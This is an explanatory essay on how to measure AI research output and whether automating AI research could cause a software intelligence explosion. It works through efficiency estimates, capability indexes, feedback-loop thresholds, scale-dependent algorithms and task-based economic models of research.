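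Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, but loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, gives the OpenAI figures Kaplan used, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

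| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If research output were measured by loss, the research that led from GPT-4o to o3 would count as having produced almost nothing. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much improvement loss doesn't capture in 19 reasoning models with public weights. At a fixed loss, the models' ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models.

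*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that losses are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the training data and on how a model splits text into tokens. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss to two years of ordinary research that reached a large training run all at once. If so, OpenAI made its discoveries earlier than the date of the drop suggests.

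Benchmarks cover the later stages of training, but each one saturates, meaning that it stops distinguishing between models as their scores near the ceiling. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% two years later, and Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that errors in the questions make it impossible to get much above 93% honestly. Capability indexes get around this by combining many benchmarks. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to place models and benchmarks on one scale of ability and difficulty. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, and harder benchmarks can replace saturated ones.

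The result still depends on which tests an index includes. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. But an index it built from WeirdML V2, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's also disagree about recent progress. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in math drives more of Epoch AI's at the high end.

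METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days counting only from 2023. The time horizon doesn't measure how much compute the model used, or how well it would do on work that is hard to score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

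### How exponents depend on the scale

Changing the output measure changes the exponents even if the research itself stays the same. Suppose a capability index behaves like the logarithm of software efficiency, and let y = ln A. Dividing the Jones equation by A gives

dy/dt = θ R^λ e^(−βy)

The parallelization exponent λ is unchanged, but an exponential replaces the power A^φ. Fitting the Jones equation to y anyway would give φ = −βy, which isn't constant. At β = 0.5, φ would be about −1.2 after a tenfold rise in efficiency and −3.5 after a thousandfold rise. Ideas would seem to be rapidly getting harder to find, even though β was constant.

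An intelligence explosion can look undramatic on such an index. The next table uses the earlier example with β = 0.5, λ = 0.6, labor as the only input and a first doubling of three months. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI gains 6.5 points each time training compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and the example assumes the same gain for efficiency.

| Year | Growth in efficiency | Index points gained |
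|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23-fold | 20 |
| 2 | 95-fold | 30 |
| 3 | about 5,400-fold | 56 |

In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite about nine months after the end of the third year. Yet the gain in the first year is only slightly above Epoch AI's trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models, which also benefited from growing training compute. The usual test for acceleration is whether the percentage growth rate is rising. Applied to y, this test would show no acceleration until efficiency had risen about 22,000-fold.

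Progress can look even slower when it is measured by loss. In the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the reducible loss, the part that a model can still eliminate, by about the same percentage. If the cut is 11%, three tenfold increases bring the reducible loss from 1 to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.70. Even if effective compute grows tenfold every year, the loss therefore falls by less each year, as though research were slowly running out of ideas.

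Another kind of rescaling is harder to notice because the Jones equation keeps its form. If B = A^k, then B follows a Jones equation with the same λ, but its β is β/k and its return to research, r, is k times that of A. For example, suppose training efficiency has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r = 1.2. If the AI labor each chip supplies rises only with the square root of training efficiency, then AI labor per chip has β = 1 and r = 0.6.

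Both values of r correctly describe the same research. It is a mistake to combine the 1.2 from the first description with the assumption that labor rises one for one with output, which is true only in the second. The model then predicts an explosion when progress would slow down. The general reason, according to Tadepalli, is that the level of technology has no natural units, so data determine its exponents only up to a common scale.

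### The output that a feedback model needs

When labor is the only input, the simple test for an explosion is whether r is above 1. This test therefore works only if the output is what multiplies research labor. In L = AK/c, that is A, the factor by which software raises the number of researcher-equivalents that a given stock of chips can run. A modeler can use another output, but must then also estimate how it converts into labor.

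The scale of the index no longer matters once both estimates are in Cunningham and colleagues' model, because the strength of a feedback loop there is the product of the elasticities along it. If Epoch AI published its index with twice as many points, research would produce twice as many points, and each point would contribute half as much to research. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would fall from 15% a point to about 7.5%, but this wouldn't change how close anyone was to reaching it.

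| Output | Does it multiply research labor? |
|---|---|
| Papers, patents, code | No |
| Training efficiency | Only as far as the same advances make models cheaper to run |
| Inference efficiency | Yes, on tasks that AI can already do |
| Effective compute | Only through its software part when chips are fixed |
| Pretraining loss | Only after conversion, and it misses later training |
| Capability index | Only after conversion into researcher-equivalents |
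| Time horizon | No, it shows which tasks AI can do and not how much labor it supplies |

Training efficiency is the most common measure of what AI research produces, but it can overstate or understate how much cheaper research makes AI labor. A better optimizer that halves the number of training steps doesn't make the finished model cheaper to run. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, takes extra training but makes AI labor cheaper.

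Measuring research output as effective compute is a problem mainly when modelers estimate r from past growth. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 2.7-fold, effective compute grows about 12-fold. In logarithms, that is 2.5 times the growth of efficiency alone, so this measure would inflate r by the same factor. Most of the growth in effective compute would stop if the number of chips were fixed.

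Tadepalli uses inference efficiency because it comes closest to the quantity in the model. He assumes that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so he also counts better work at the same cost as a gain in efficiency. But his main estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and nobody knows whether the cost of choosing and running experiments has fallen at the same rate as the cost of answering those questions.

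Capability indexes have the opposite weakness, because they can rise while labor per chip stays the same. At γ = 0.2, which is within Cunningham and colleagues' range, the 15.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 would make one copy of o1 worth about 22 copies of GPT-4o. If o1 gained those points by using 22 times as much compute on each task, the same chips would supply no more labor than before. o1 might still do research that GPT-4o couldn't do at all, but that would widen the range of tasks rather than increase the amount of labor.

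### How fast efficiency is growing

Estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from almost nothing to tenfold. The last column of the table converts each rate to log points (the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple) and divides it by 0.86, Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research labor at leading companies. The result is only a rough guide to how much the choice of estimate matters, because some of the rates come from years when research labor grew at a different pace.

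| What the estimate covers | Period | Yearly gain | Log points | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training advances that help equally at every scale | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Small models, by benchmark score | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Training time to GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Pretraining compute for fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.2 |
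| Inference compute for a fixed GPQA score | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI's figure for AI software | – | 3- to 4-fold | 1.10–1.39 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Training compute, from many benchmarks | – | 6-fold | 1.79 | 2.1 |
| Rumored figures from AI companies | – | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 |

The pretraining figure, often rounded to threefold, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 models. None is later than 2023, so the figure covers a period before reasoning models. Its 95% interval is 1.8- to 6.3-fold. Tadepalli takes the inference figure from an analysis of open-weight model prices, adjusted for better hardware. Its 90% interval is 1.5- to 6.8-fold. These intervals overlap, so several rows of the table could be imprecise measurements of the same rate. Tadepalli pools the inference figure with three estimates from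 training and gets 0.92 log points, or 2.5-fold, a year.

Much of the remaining gap comes from what counts as performance. The sixfold estimate is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI. Benchmark scores include the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss leaves out. If each factor of e in effective compute adds 6.5 points, Ivanov's 6.9 points a year at fixed loss are equivalent to about 2.9-fold more effective compute a year. Multiplying that by the 2.7-fold gain in pretraining gives nearly eightfold, which is between the two highest estimates. The calculation mixes different models and years, but it shows that a threefold and an eightfold estimate needn't contradict each other. The higher one may be the wrong input for a feedback model, because part of it comes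 from using more compute on each answer.

The tenfold figure is a rumor. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies arrive at it by calculating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model. The newest model is usually the largest, so the result includes gains that appear only at larger scale. The lowest figure in the table leaves out all such gains.

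Even after excluding better hardware and larger runs, some of the measured progress may come from data rather than algorithms. Ho and Whitfill had proposed separating the two by training old designs on new data. Patel and Han (2026) did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design, with its training settings, and a public collection of text. They then trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years. On a log scale, data account for roughly two-thirds of that gain, and design improvements alone amount to only 24% a year.

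The largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26, so those runs could still be a million times larger than Patel and Han's. Patel and Han give two reasons why data may matter less at that size. First, large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, so they gain less from careful filtering. Second, much of the work on model design made large runs possible by keeping training stable across thousands of chips, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments.

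Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. This is compatible with Patel and Han, because "algorithmic" in such statements usually means everything except compute, including data.

In a feedback model, whether AI researchers can produce more of a gain matters more than where it came from. Better data can raise inference efficiency, since a small model trained on good text can match a larger one trained on poor text. Ryan Greenblatt told Patel that many past improvements in data look like things automated researchers could find by training models on different mixtures and comparing them. This would speed up data work along with everything else, but it would require more compute for experiments. Filtering can improve a fixed stock of human writing only so far. Synthetic data could extend that stock, but Patel and Han didn't test it. If companies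 instead got their gains by buying text or paying experts to write it, those purchases belong in the production function as a third input. In a model with only labor and compute, their effect would be wrongly attributed to research.

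## Separating research output from model capabilities

A company can make its next model more capable without discovering anything, by buying better training text or using more chips for the training run. Most of the economic models discussed so far leave out these gains because they link research effort directly to software efficiency, and efficiency directly to more AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues split the process into two stages. Research produces better algorithms, which then combine with training compute and data to produce capabilities.

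### The two stages

In symbols, the stages are

dA/dt = f(L, C, E, K, A)

C = h(A, T, D)

The first function gives the rate at which researchers improve algorithms. It depends on human labor L, the capabilities C of the AI systems that help, experiment compute E, inference compute K and existing algorithmic efficiency A. The second function gives the capabilities of a model trained with efficiency A, training compute T and data D. Those capabilities then become the input C in the first function, because a more capable model does more or better research.

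A rise in efficiency therefore affects later discoveries in two ways. It makes new ideas easier or harder to find, with an elasticity of φ, as in the Jones equation. It also makes models more capable, which speeds up research, and the strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. With human labor, chips and data fixed, progress accelerates if

φ + (elasticity of discovery to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

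The left side is the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If discovery rises by more than 1%, the percentage growth rate of efficiency goes up. For example, suppose φ is 0.5 and 1% more efficiency makes models 2% more capable. If 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2%, the left side is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the growth rate falls by 7% with each doubling of efficiency. If it raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%, the left side is 1.1, and the growth rate rises by 7% with each doubling.

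### What a single equation hides

Training compute can substitute for better algorithms in the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capabilities depend on the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T), so multiplying either one by e adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, which adds 9.8 points. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency adds another 7.1. The total of 16.9 is close to the 16.6 points a year that the best models have gained.

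By this rough accounting, larger training runs produced more than half of past progress. If the stock of chips were fixed, that part would stop, and algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast just to keep capabilities growing at their old rate. A model that tracks only efficiency would show this as a large acceleration.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration isn't explained by faster growth in training compute. Todd had suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain a jump in Anthropic's scores. If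 Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its old pace, and its earlier gains were split between compute and algorithms as above, its algorithmic progress must have become about three times as fast.

A single equation also leaves out the time each cycle of the loop takes, including the time to train a new model. A minimum time per cycle rules out infinite growth in finite time, though growth can still be doubly exponential if the time per cycle is fixed. Ord proves that even shrinking cycles allow infinite growth only if they shorten fast enough. Infinitely many cycles fit into one year if the nth takes 1/2^n years, but only finitely many fit before any given date if the nth takes 1/n years, because the total time then has no limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this delay and allows for part of each gain to be lost during development.

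Finally, a single A combines training and inference efficiency. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat them as separate lines of research, each of which speeds up the other. Suppose a 1% gain in training efficiency raises the rate of training discoveries by 0.8%, and the equivalent figure for inference is 0.7%. Neither line accelerates on its own. But if a 1% gain in either also raises the rate of discoveries in the other by 0.25%, both accelerate, because 0.25 × 0.25 is slightly more than 0.2 × 0.3, the product of the two shortfalls from 1%.

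### Fifteen percent per index point

To put numbers on the loop condition, Cunningham and colleagues first combine people, AI researchers and experiments into research effort R. Moving φ to the right side and dividing by 1−φ then gives

r × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

They set the return to research, r, to 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year. The elasticity of capabilities to efficiency is 6.5 when C is defined as e raised to the index score. The elasticity of research effort to capabilities must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

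For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each index point has raised productivity since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't show clearly that AI made engineers more productive, so the calculation starts from no gain. Anthropic's staff later reported a roughly fourfold gain, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, which works out to about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that value the product in the condition is about 0.56, so the loop is a little more than half as strong as the condition requires.

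The 9% is the least reliable number here. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain behind it very likely an overestimate. That gain comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points measure the distance to a different model. The gain also describes engineers' productivity, whereas the condition concerns total research effort. With Kwa's labor weight, the fourfold gain becomes a 2.1-fold gain for research as a whole, or about 5% a point.

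The 9% could also be wrong in the other direction, because it is an average over 16 points, and whether progress accelerates now depends on the value of the next point. If the first eight points brought a 1.2-fold gain and the next eight raised the total to fourfold, each of the last eight was worth about 16%, which is roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

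The threshold depends on r, and the threefold growth in efficiency comes from data that end in 2023. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated, r would be 1.6 and the threshold would be about 9%, the same as the estimated value of a point. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reach a given capability with the least training compute. It estimates yearly gains of 16- to 60-fold, which would lower the threshold to between 4% and 6%.

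Counting the recent growth in the number of AI researchers would raise the threshold, because research effort would have grown more than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because they don't know what share of research spending goes to AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has begun to report how the company allocates its compute, which may eventually help.

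In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because the threshold moves so much, the calculation is more useful for showing which quantities companies should measure than for judging whether progress is now self-sustaining.

### Algorithms that need scale

Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best-measured of the three terms. But this figure comes from comparing models with different amounts of training compute, and it applies to algorithms only if a new method helps small and large training runs equally. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, such a method raises the whole line by the same amount, while a scale-dependent method makes the line steeper, so companies with larger budgets gain more from it.

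Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced components of a small transformer, such as the optimizer or the normalization method, one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from LSTMs (the recurrent networks that came before transformers), they improved it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain found by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data and other methods they didn't test brings the total to about 76-fold.

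Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. To reach an easy loss target, the transformers needed about an eighth of the compute the LSTMs did. For a harder target, they needed only one twenty-ninth. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 models gives a 352-fold advantage. A second scale-dependent gain, of 3.7-fold, came from the "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. The researchers can account for a gain of about 3,360-fold at the 2023 level of compute, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a log scale.

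Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence against scale-free progress. That seems too strong, because the 352-fold figure extrapolates a difference in slopes far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also tested for changing slopes in historical data and judged the effect negligible. Still, the advantage of transformers grew even within the range of the experiments.

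To show what scale dependence could do to the loop, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms raise capabilities only while there is enough training compute to make use of them.

| Quality of algorithms, A | Capabilities at T = 100 | Capabilities at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
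| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At T = 100, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000, and further discoveries can't raise them more. Once A exceeds T, the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency is zero, which breaks the loop. A company with free research labor could keep discovering better algorithms, but its models wouldn't improve until it could train them with more compute. This ceiling doesn't depend on a shortage of experiments, so it would remain even if labor could perfectly replace experiment compute.

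Scale dependence also distorts estimates of past progress. Researchers usually infer A by dividing capabilities by training compute. In the third row of the table, this ratio rises from 100 to 1,000 when T rises from 100 to 1,000. Nobody has discovered a better algorithm, but the estimate shows a tenfold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic example, a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same "mixture of experts" design. Their efficiency rises 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

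If part of the measured growth in efficiency actually reflects growth in training compute, r is too high for a world with fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues put the small-scale rate of efficiency growth implied by Gundlach and colleagues' results at 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, r is 0.37 and the threshold rises from 15% to 42% per index point. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further by assuming that algorithmic progress is tied to investment in compute, which rules out a software-only singularity.

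Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this argument. Perhaps algorithms work best at large scale because companies were scaling up and wanted algorithms for large runs. A company that expected its compute to stay fixed would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

The reply is plausible, but academics with small budgets had good reason to look for such methods throughout 2012–2023, and Gundlach and colleagues still found less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. But they ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han's 44-fold gain in six years came mostly from data, which suggests that small-scale progress may have been faster than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

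Even with a fixed stock of chips, a company can increase its training compute. In 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute, so a company in that position could make a run up to ten times larger by giving up its experiments. In the extreme example, this one-time increase would raise capabilities a hundredfold if the company already had algorithms good enough to use the extra compute. A company could also buy more chips with revenue from its more capable models, but Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower, and the result would no longer be a software intelligence explosion.

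### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop depends on AI that is good at AI research, but such AI may not be good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities appear in the loop condition.

Broad capabilities accelerate only if progress in algorithms keeps carrying over to them. Suppose the sum in the loop condition is 1.1, but each 1% rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capabilities to efficiency by 0.2%. Subtracting 0.2 from the sum gives 0.9. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate then rises 7%, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls 7%. This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to make AI better than people at optimizing algorithms, but a lack of data limits it in other practical work.

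Reinforcement learning makes such a split more likely, because it is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML V2 may have failed to accelerate because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight limits. One benchmark is weak evidence, but METR's estimate for Anthropic also rests largely on tasks with clear answers.

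The distinction also matters for the calibration, which uses a general index to represent research ability. If models improve faster at research than at the other tasks in the index, each index point comes with a larger gain in research productivity, and the 9% could rise quickly without any change in how the loop works. Narrow progress might also lead to broader progress later. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to optimize benchmarks could discover how to make models learn from much less data, which would help them in many other kinds of work.

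### Growth spurts

AI may also be good at improving only some of the algorithms that a company needs. In the earlier example of two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the two, A₁ and A₂:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI researchers improve the second process but can't help with the first, the benefit depends on what share of the compute the second process used at the start.

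| Initial share of compute | Overall gain if AI improves the process 10-fold | Overall gain if AI improves it 100-fold | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ equals the second process's current share of the compute. In the middle row, this share falls from 90% to 47% after a tenfold improvement in A₂ and to 8% after a hundredfold one. The loop through capabilities weakens at the same rate, so progress that was accelerating fades until AI also learns to improve the first process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The loop condition can hold at the start of a spurt, but it doesn't show how long the spurt will last.

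They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making inference faster, and least with new model architectures, which take many resources to test. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the change of architecture from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain at 2023 scale, measured in logs. The Chinchilla correction may have been hard to find for a similar reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that developers took years to find it partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

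## Automating research task by task

Growth spurts end because AI speeds up some of the work and leaves the rest as slow as before. Economists study this problem with models that divide production into many small tasks and let machines take over more of them each year. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this approach to research itself. (The two Joneses are Charles, who wrote the equation for how ideas accumulate, and Benjamin, who derived the "speed limit" for research.)

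Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks, which are complements (σ is below 1). People can do every task, and AI can do a share s of them. A company has L human researchers and enough AI systems to do the work of X more. If the AI systems do everything they can and people do the rest, each automated task gets X/s units of labor, each human task gets L/(1−s), and research effort is

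R = [s(X/s)^ρ + (1−s)(L/(1−s))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with ρ negative.

As the share of tasks automated, s, rises, people concentrate on fewer tasks and AI labor is spread over more. When tasks are complements, automation therefore has the same effect as making human labor more productive and AI labor less productive. It raises output only while each automated task gets more labor than each task done by people.

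In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. The task model produces the same effect. As AI labor becomes cheap, the tasks it performs make up a shrinking share of the cost of research, and human tasks come to make up nearly all of it. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve. Aghion and colleagues mention that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have made only modest gains in efficiency and face physical limits. Economic growth hasn't accelerated over that period, despite the faster computers.

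Automation can still sustain growth even if it is never complete. If AI takes over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed staff concentrates on an exponentially shrinking share of tasks. With σ = 0.5 and plenty of AI labor, this raises research effort by 23% a year, as much as hiring 23% more people each year would.

### Waiting for experiments

Baumol's effect is easiest to see in the time a project takes. Suppose a project lasts ten weeks, and its researchers spend four of them waiting for training runs. If AI makes everything else instant, the project takes four weeks, so it goes 2.5 times faster. Making everything else merely ten times faster already gives a speedup of 2.2, and waiting then fills 87% of the project. (The 40% is only an illustration.)

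Waiting limits fast-thinking AI researchers in the same way. Under what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, a project's speedup can't exceed 1 divided by the share of its time that can't shrink. A company with many projects may gain less. Suppose it has ten under way, and each takes ten weeks, including four weeks of experiments. The company completes one project a week, and on average four are running experiments. Suppose those four keep all its chips busy. If all the other work became instant, the chips could still run only four projects at a time, each for four weeks, so the company would still complete one a week. Each result would arrive sooner, which would help later projects build on it, but to get more results the company would need idle chips or experiments that use less compute.

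The limit is less strict if researchers can redesign the work. If they learn to get the same answer from runs half as long, on the same number of chips, waiting falls to two weeks. The project then takes a fifth of its original time, and the company completes twice as many projects.

Other redesigns save time but use more compute. Suppose the four weeks consist of three runs in sequence, and each of the first two has two possible results that determine which run comes next. With free labor, the researchers could prepare all seven runs they might need and start them together. This would cut the waiting to a third and make the project 7.5 times faster. But the project would use seven runs instead of three, so a company whose chips are already busy would complete fewer than half as many projects.

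*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes redesign as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Similarly, AI researchers will always have to find out whether a method works, and a full-size training run is only one way to do that. When tasks are defined this broadly, the four weeks of waiting are part of the current procedure, and a different procedure could shorten them.

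Redesign can also create work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that as AI takes on more of the research, people may shift toward checking that it designed and ran the experiments correctly. If the checking adds a week to the four-week project, the speedup falls from 2.5 to 2.

### Research capacity with people and AI

Tadepalli applies the task model to a software intelligence explosion, partly to avoid the conclusion that enough novices could replace any expert. He writes the same formula in terms of σ and calls the result research capacity:

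R = [s^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds while s is at most X/(L+X). Above that, the company has too little AI labor for all the tasks AI can do, so people go back to doing some of them, and capacity is L + X.

If AI labor becomes unlimited, the first term in the bracket goes to zero, because its exponent is negative. What remains is a ceiling set by the human tasks:

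L(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

With half the tasks automated and σ = 0.61, this gives the limit of about 6 times human output mentioned earlier. A factor of 2 comes from people putting all their time into the remaining half of the tasks, so each gets twice as much labor. A further factor of 3 comes from abundant AI work partly making up for scarce human work. If tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), only the factor of 2 would remain.

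The table shows how close a company gets to the ceiling, as a multiple of what its people could do alone.

| AI researcher-equivalents per person | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | about 210 | about 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 | about 134,000 |

With half the tasks automated, going from 100 AI researchers per person to 1,000 adds almost nothing. With only ten per person, going from 90% automation to 99% adds nothing, because there aren't enough AI researchers to do the extra tasks. A company therefore has to increase both automation and the number of AI researchers per person.

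### Two conditions for an explosion

To see whether progress accelerates, Tadepalli links both inputs to the level of AI technology, A. AI labor grows as A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ). The ceiling then rises as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and in the long run capacity follows whichever grows more slowly, AI labor or the ceiling. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R^λ/A^β, so it keeps rising only if both of these hold:

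efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1−σ)β

If only the first condition holds, AI keeps improving at the tasks it already does, but the tasks left to people limit research progress. If only the second holds, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but the company's fixed stock of chips can't supply enough AI labor to do it. People always keep some tasks in this model, but an explosion can still happen if their share of tasks shrinks fast enough.

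Dividing each left side by its right side gives two returns, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 from the earlier discussion of growth rates.

The return on capability takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the length of tasks instead. He assumes that a model with a time horizon of eight hours can do every task that takes a skilled person up to eight hours, and none that takes longer. He attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon since 2023 to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the number of chips were fixed.

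He then estimates how much work each doubling of the horizon automates. For 96 tasks that METR had timed people on, he calculated the share of total hours in tasks above a given length. Beyond four hours, this share falls by about 60% each time the length doubles, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Combining these numbers gives a return on capability of 3.45, well above 1.

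The return of 3.45 depends heavily on a few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the return falls to about 1.4. Also using the slower growth of time horizons since 2019 lowers it to about 0.9. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which makes them easier to automate than much of research.

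Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that varied all these inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges that he chose to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter constraint, as it was in 80% of simulations.

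### Tasks that only compute can do

Tadepalli's model has no experiment compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A third group of tasks would be a simple way to add it. Suppose that neither people nor AI researchers can do a share q of research tasks, because those tasks consist of running experiments. The bracket in the capacity formula then gets another term:

q^(1/σ) E^((σ−1)/σ)

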